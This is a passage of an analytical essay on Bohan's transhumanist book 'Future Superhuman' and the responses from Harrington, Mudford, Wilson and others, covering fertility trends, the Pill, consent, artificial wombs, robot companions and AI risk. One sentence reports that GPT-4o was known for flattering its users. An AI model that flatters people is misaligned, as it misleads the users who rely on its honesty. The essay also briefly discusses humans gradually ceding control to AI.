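A basic income would be expensive but conceivable even now. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, or about a tenth of the economy. Faster growth would make that easier to afford, but governments would still have to decide who pays. If wages keep shrinking as a share of income, governments that rely on taxing them will have to get more from profits and wealth. Bohan passes over this problem quickly, which is odd given how little faith she has in politicians.

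### Birth rates

Falling fertility is the easiest forecast to check against statistics. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the global rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The UN's baseline for 2026 is about 2.23, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, a news report on an August 2026 paper by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick. They argue that the world has probably already fallen below the replacement rate, at which each generation just replaces itself. They put the global replacement rate at about 2.2.

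The UN expects global fertility to fall below the replacement rate about two decades from now. According to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's figures have world population peaking at about 9 billion around 2056, whereas the UN projects growth to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

National figures mostly show the same trend. American births fell by 1 per cent in 2025, to about 3.6 million, and the general fertility rate slipped to 53.1 births for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, according to the CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026). The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Birth registrations up 2.6% in 2025* (2026) reports that the rate in Australia, Bohan's own country, rose slightly, from 1.481 to 1.497 births per woman, but it had been 1.8 a decade earlier.

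Bohan was right that fertility would keep falling, though extending the existing trend would have given the same prediction. She also suggested a cause, listing falling fertility among the things to expect "as we become more enmeshed with smart technologies". The timing gives that explanation little support, because women had about five children each on average in the 1960s and most of the fall since then came before the iPhone.

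## What her hosts and opponents disputed

### The Pill as the first transhumanist technology

Bohan associated falling fertility with smart technologies. Mary Harrington, her opponent in the UnHerd debate, started from an older technology, the contraceptive pill, and argued that people no longer need to guess how transhumanism will turn out. In her opening remarks, Harrington dated the transhumanist era to the Pill's legalisation in the United States in 1960 and in Britain a year later. Earlier medicine, she said, tried to fix what had gone wrong with a body, whereas the Pill interrupts a healthy process because somebody wants it interrupted. By that standard, nearly every adult woman in the developed world is a transhumanist. (She was answering a passage in *Future Superhuman* where, in her paraphrase, Bohan suggests that few women call themselves transhumanists because men are typically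 more abstract, systemic thinkers.)

Harrington thinks the experiment went badly. She argues that social and legal norms used to manage the consequences of female fertility, but that after the Pill a "sexual marketplace" replaced them. This suited people with money and status and made poor or trafficked women more likely to become commodities. She expects the same from a cure for ageing, which she thinks would cost too much for most people, help the powerful keep their power, and perhaps require tissue from people poor enough to sell it.

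How well transhumanism has turned out so far depends largely on which technologies count. On a Monash University podcast, *‘What Happens Next?’: Are Humans About to Evolve?* (Monash Lens, 2023), the designer Leah Heiss said that people have "been transhuman for a long time", and the host suggested that even wearing glasses might qualify. If glasses count, the results look very good. Harrington can exclude them because they correct a fault, while the Pill, as she told The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, "breaks something that's working". But the Pill is also partly a repair, since American regulators first approved it in 1957 as a treatment for menstrual disorders, and pregnancy can injure or kill a healthy woman.

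Harrington told the audience there were more than six decades of data, but she left out most of what women had gained. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found in 2002 that American women who could get the Pill while young and single married later and were more likely to enter professions such as law and medicine. Caitlin Myers, another economist, later gave legal abortion more of the credit for delaying marriage and motherhood. On either account, women gained control over when they had children. This doesn't rule out the harms Harrington described, but a judgment of the era has to include the gains as well as the harms.

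Her forecast about price has a similar problem, because the Pill became cheap. A treatment for ageing might too, and governments that pay for pensions and hospitals would have good reason to subsidise it. Inequality between countries would be harder to fix. Shaun Gregory, a cardiovascular engineer, told the Monash podcast that an implantable heart device can cost more than A$100,000. Australia's public insurer, Medicare, covers it, but poorer countries can't afford such devices and often lack the staff to implant them. Cheaper materials might not help much, since most of the price comes from expenses such as insurance and regulatory approval. Harrington also has a point about who sells tissue, since American companies already pay people for blood plasma and few of the sellers are rich.

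Harrington also argued that anyone who really believes people are "ape-brained meatsacks", as Bohan calls them, has no reason to oppose infanticide, a market in organs, or engineering the masses to be docile. She said these things are repellent only if human beings have a special status. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama had made a related argument in 2004, when he called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea and suggested that equality might be its first victim.

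But one can object to all three without a theory of human nature. Exploiting a desperate person for a kidney harms someone who can suffer and who has plans, and cruelty to animals is wrong for similar reasons. Bohan could have given this answer, since sentience came first on her list of what is worth preserving. But it protects newborn babies less securely than Harrington's view does. The philosopher Peter Singer, who bases ethics on interests rather than species membership, has defended infanticide in some cases. Harrington's worry therefore has some basis, although Iran has had a legal kidney market for decades for reasons unrelated to transhumanism.

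UnHerd published Bohan's replies only on video, and the written accounts of the evening come from critics of transhumanism. MercatorNet's *Are you just an ‘ape-brained meatsack’* called the debate fascinating, quoted Harrington at length and reported none of Bohan's answers. BioEdge's *Are we already living in a transhumanist reality?* is shorter and opens with the same sentences, so the two amount to one account.

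Bohan's radio definition, in which transhumanists keep the humanists' tools and add new ones, is probably the best guide to how she would answer the charge of throwing out humanism. She and Harrington may have been closer on practical matters. Harrington didn't think anyone could put transhumanism "back in its box", and proposed holding on to the humanist view of people and defending those without power against the biotechnology business. Bohan could agree to defend them without changing her philosophy.

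### Whether anyone agreed to this

Sarah Wilson, the host of *Wild*, was more concerned about permission. She wrote in her description of the episode that transhumanists consider it moot to ask whether people would or should use these technologies, because the train "has well and truly left the station". She was paraphrasing, but the book gave her some reason to. UNSW Press told readers that "we're hurtling towards a superhuman future", and Neil Mudford's hostile review of the book, *AI, AI, Oh??*, quotes Bohan as saying that "we're heading for a future that is post-biological".

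Mudford also quotes her view that this century's "most crucial task" is to invent minds less tribal and short-sighted than ours. This advice is hard to reconcile with the first statement, which is a forecast, because nobody needs urging to do what will happen anyway. If the outcome depends on what people choose, Wilson was right to ask who gets to choose.

People can also accept one of these technologies and refuse another. Less than a month before Bohan spoke to RNZ, Australia's parliament legalised mitochondrial donation after public consultation and a conscience vote. The technique lets a woman avoid passing on a rare genetic disease by using another woman's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. A girl born this way can pass the donated mitochondria on to her children.

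Karinne Ludlow, a legal scholar at Monash, discussed this law on the university's podcast. She isn't fond of slippery-slope arguments, because "we can put a boundary wherever we choose to". But she warned that once the public accepts a justification for one change, people can use it to argue for the next, such as editing the rest of an embryo's genes.

Wilson's complaint fits AI much better than medicine. OpenAI released ChatGPT without a public vote about two months after her episode. A couple can decline IVF, but nobody can opt out of a world with advanced AI, so individual choice doesn't settle the matter. Bohan's side could fairly answer that nobody voted on electricity or the internet either, and that a public veto can leave sick people waiting for treatments that others find distasteful. That is a good answer for technologies that people can later restrict or withdraw, but a poor one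 for anything that could cause human extinction, which Bohan thinks AI might do.

Mudford doubted that people would ever "happily hand over control" to machines or AI-enhanced humans. He expected them to recognise a threat and fight it, if only with a press campaign that got the funding withdrawn. He may be right about an open transfer of power. But people can also give up control gradually, by delegating one task after another because the machine does it better, and they may not see any single step as a loss of control.

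Mudford's other argument is harder to answer. Bohan accepts that the AI must be altruistic, and she quotes a warning from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that other people are working on the easier problem of building AI regardless of safety. Mudford replied that if humanity could agree on one beneficial system and stop everyone else from building bad ones, it could almost certainly solve its other problems without an AI-run world. He overstates this a little, since a treaty on one technology might be easier than fixing everything else. Still, Bohan's plan requires people to cooperate effectively before they have an AI to help them.

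Bohan answered some critics in advance in her preface, where she asked readers to consider whether fear lay beneath their discomfort and made them want to "dismiss or deride" her ideas. She also said she was open to solid counterarguments. Mudford read the passage as an attack on her critics' courage, and that reading seems fair. Fear can distort judgement, but it can also be justified, as Bohan's own fear of AI may have been.

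One listener to *Wild* connected Bohan with longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. The connection is partly through the institute where she worked, whose founder, Nick Bostrom, helped develop the ideas behind longtermism. Wilson had also already interviewed William MacAskill, another leading longtermist. The listener understood Bohan to fear that putting today's frightened people first could deny trillions of future people a good life. This is one person's report of a conversation, but the argument it describes could justify overriding any public consultation, because the unborn would always outnumber the people consulted.

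Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, groups it with transhumanism and five other outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL. R.U. Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, asked Torres whether many people really accept the whole bundle. The question is worth asking about Bohan too. The disasters she fears would kill people alive now, so her case doesn't depend on trillions of future people. Longtermism doesn't favour haste. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, because the future could be so long, slightly reducing the risk of extinction is worth far more than reaching that future sooner. By that reasoning, a longtermist should want AI to be developed more slowly if that makes it safer.

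### Artificial wombs and robot lovers

Wilson asked whether people would use artificial wombs to avoid "the bother and pain of pregnancy", and whether they should. The bioethicist Evie Kendal has made a fuller case for them. According to Technoprogressive Hub's *Science Fiction and Artificial Wombs*, she argued in an earlier book, *Equal Opportunity and the Case for State Sponsored Ectogenesis*, that they may be necessary for genuine equality between men and women. Ectogenesis means gestation outside the body. State sponsorship would address part of Harrington's objection, because public money could stop artificial wombs from becoming a luxury.

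However, pregnancy may not be the main obstacle women face at work. In a 2021 study of Danish families, Henrik Kleven and two other economists found that, in the long run, women's earnings fell by about as much after adopting a child as after giving birth to one. If that holds elsewhere, a machine that replaced nine months of pregnancy would do little for equal pay. It would still spare women pain and danger and help those who cannot carry a child. The best-known artificial-womb experiment had the more modest aim of helping to save babies born far too early. In 2017 doctors in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in fluid-filled bags for up to four weeks.

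On sex with robots, Wilson mentioned "particularly worrying effects on men and dating" but didn't say in her description what they were. She may have meant that men who do badly at dating would stop trying. In Mudford's account of the book, Bohan imagines an only child called Mia, whose virtual friend Alexa learns her interests, stays with her as she grows up and might eventually become her life partner. Bohan also cites studies and testimonials suggesting that sex robots help lonely people, and writes that we "need a gram of soma", the drug that keeps everyone content in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

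Mudford thought people would quickly tire of a partner who never contradicted them, unless they were as shallow as the robot. He was probably wrong. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, and so many people complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

He also worried that Mia would not learn to deal with real people, who have moods and opinions of their own. This is a better objection, and it is more serious if Alexa never bores Mia, because she will then have less reason to put up with the girl next door. Bohan's comparison to soma is strange, because in the novel soma stops people from wanting to change a bad society. Mudford understood her to mean a temporary comfort during a difficult transition, but people may not want to give it up if it works.

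### What counts as human, and how much risk to take

Neither John Danaher nor FUTURES Podcast has published a transcript, so the views of Bohan's fellow panellists, Steve Fuller and Anders Sandberg, are clearer from their other work than from anything in print about the panel.

The panel spent about nine minutes on morphological freedom, the right to alter one's own body. Sandberg had defended this right in an essay two decades earlier, including the right to refuse alteration. The right to refuse protects people from a government that wants to improve them, but it protects them less from competition. If most applicants for a job have paid for a better memory, someone who used their legal right to refuse the treatment may not get the job.

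The right also barely covers changes that children inherit. Ludlow said that her grandchildren might wear glasses, perhaps even hers, but that this would be their choice. If she changed her genes so that they never needed glasses, they would have no say. A parent who edits an embryo can't defend it as a decision about their own body. The child's lack of say isn't a decisive objection to gene editing, though, because parents already make many lasting choices for their children.

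The next topics were who counts as human and who counts as a person. Fuller uses "cishuman", a critical term modelled on "cisgender", for the idea that only someone born a member of *Homo sapiens* can qualify as human. He writes that on a cishuman view of transhumanism, "only certain upright apes are eligible to become transhuman".

This dispute affects what Bohan's good outcome would mean. If a digital mind can be human, humanity might be saved even if no biological people were left at the end of the century. Mudford took the opposite view, that people who handed control to a superior species would become its servants or disappear. Fuller's broader definition doesn't remove that worry, because calling the new minds human would not make them treat biological people well. It also would not keep anyone now living alive unless they could really become one of those minds.

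On the podcast's list of topics, risk-taking comes only 34 seconds after existential risk. The speakers evidently discussed the two subjects together, though they may have returned to extinction under another heading. Fuller is known for favouring risk. In *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, David and Meredith summarise his and Lipinska's claim that precaution against harm holds back human potential.

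That claim is reasonable for an adult who volunteers for an experimental treatment. The volunteer accepts the danger, and if the treatment fails, doctors can learn from it and try something else. But with a technology that could kill everyone, most of the people at risk never volunteered, and nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Bohan shares Fuller's impatience with human limits, but she also worked with Sandberg at an institute devoted to preventing extinction. She could be bold about what people do to their own bodies and cautious about AI without contradicting herself.
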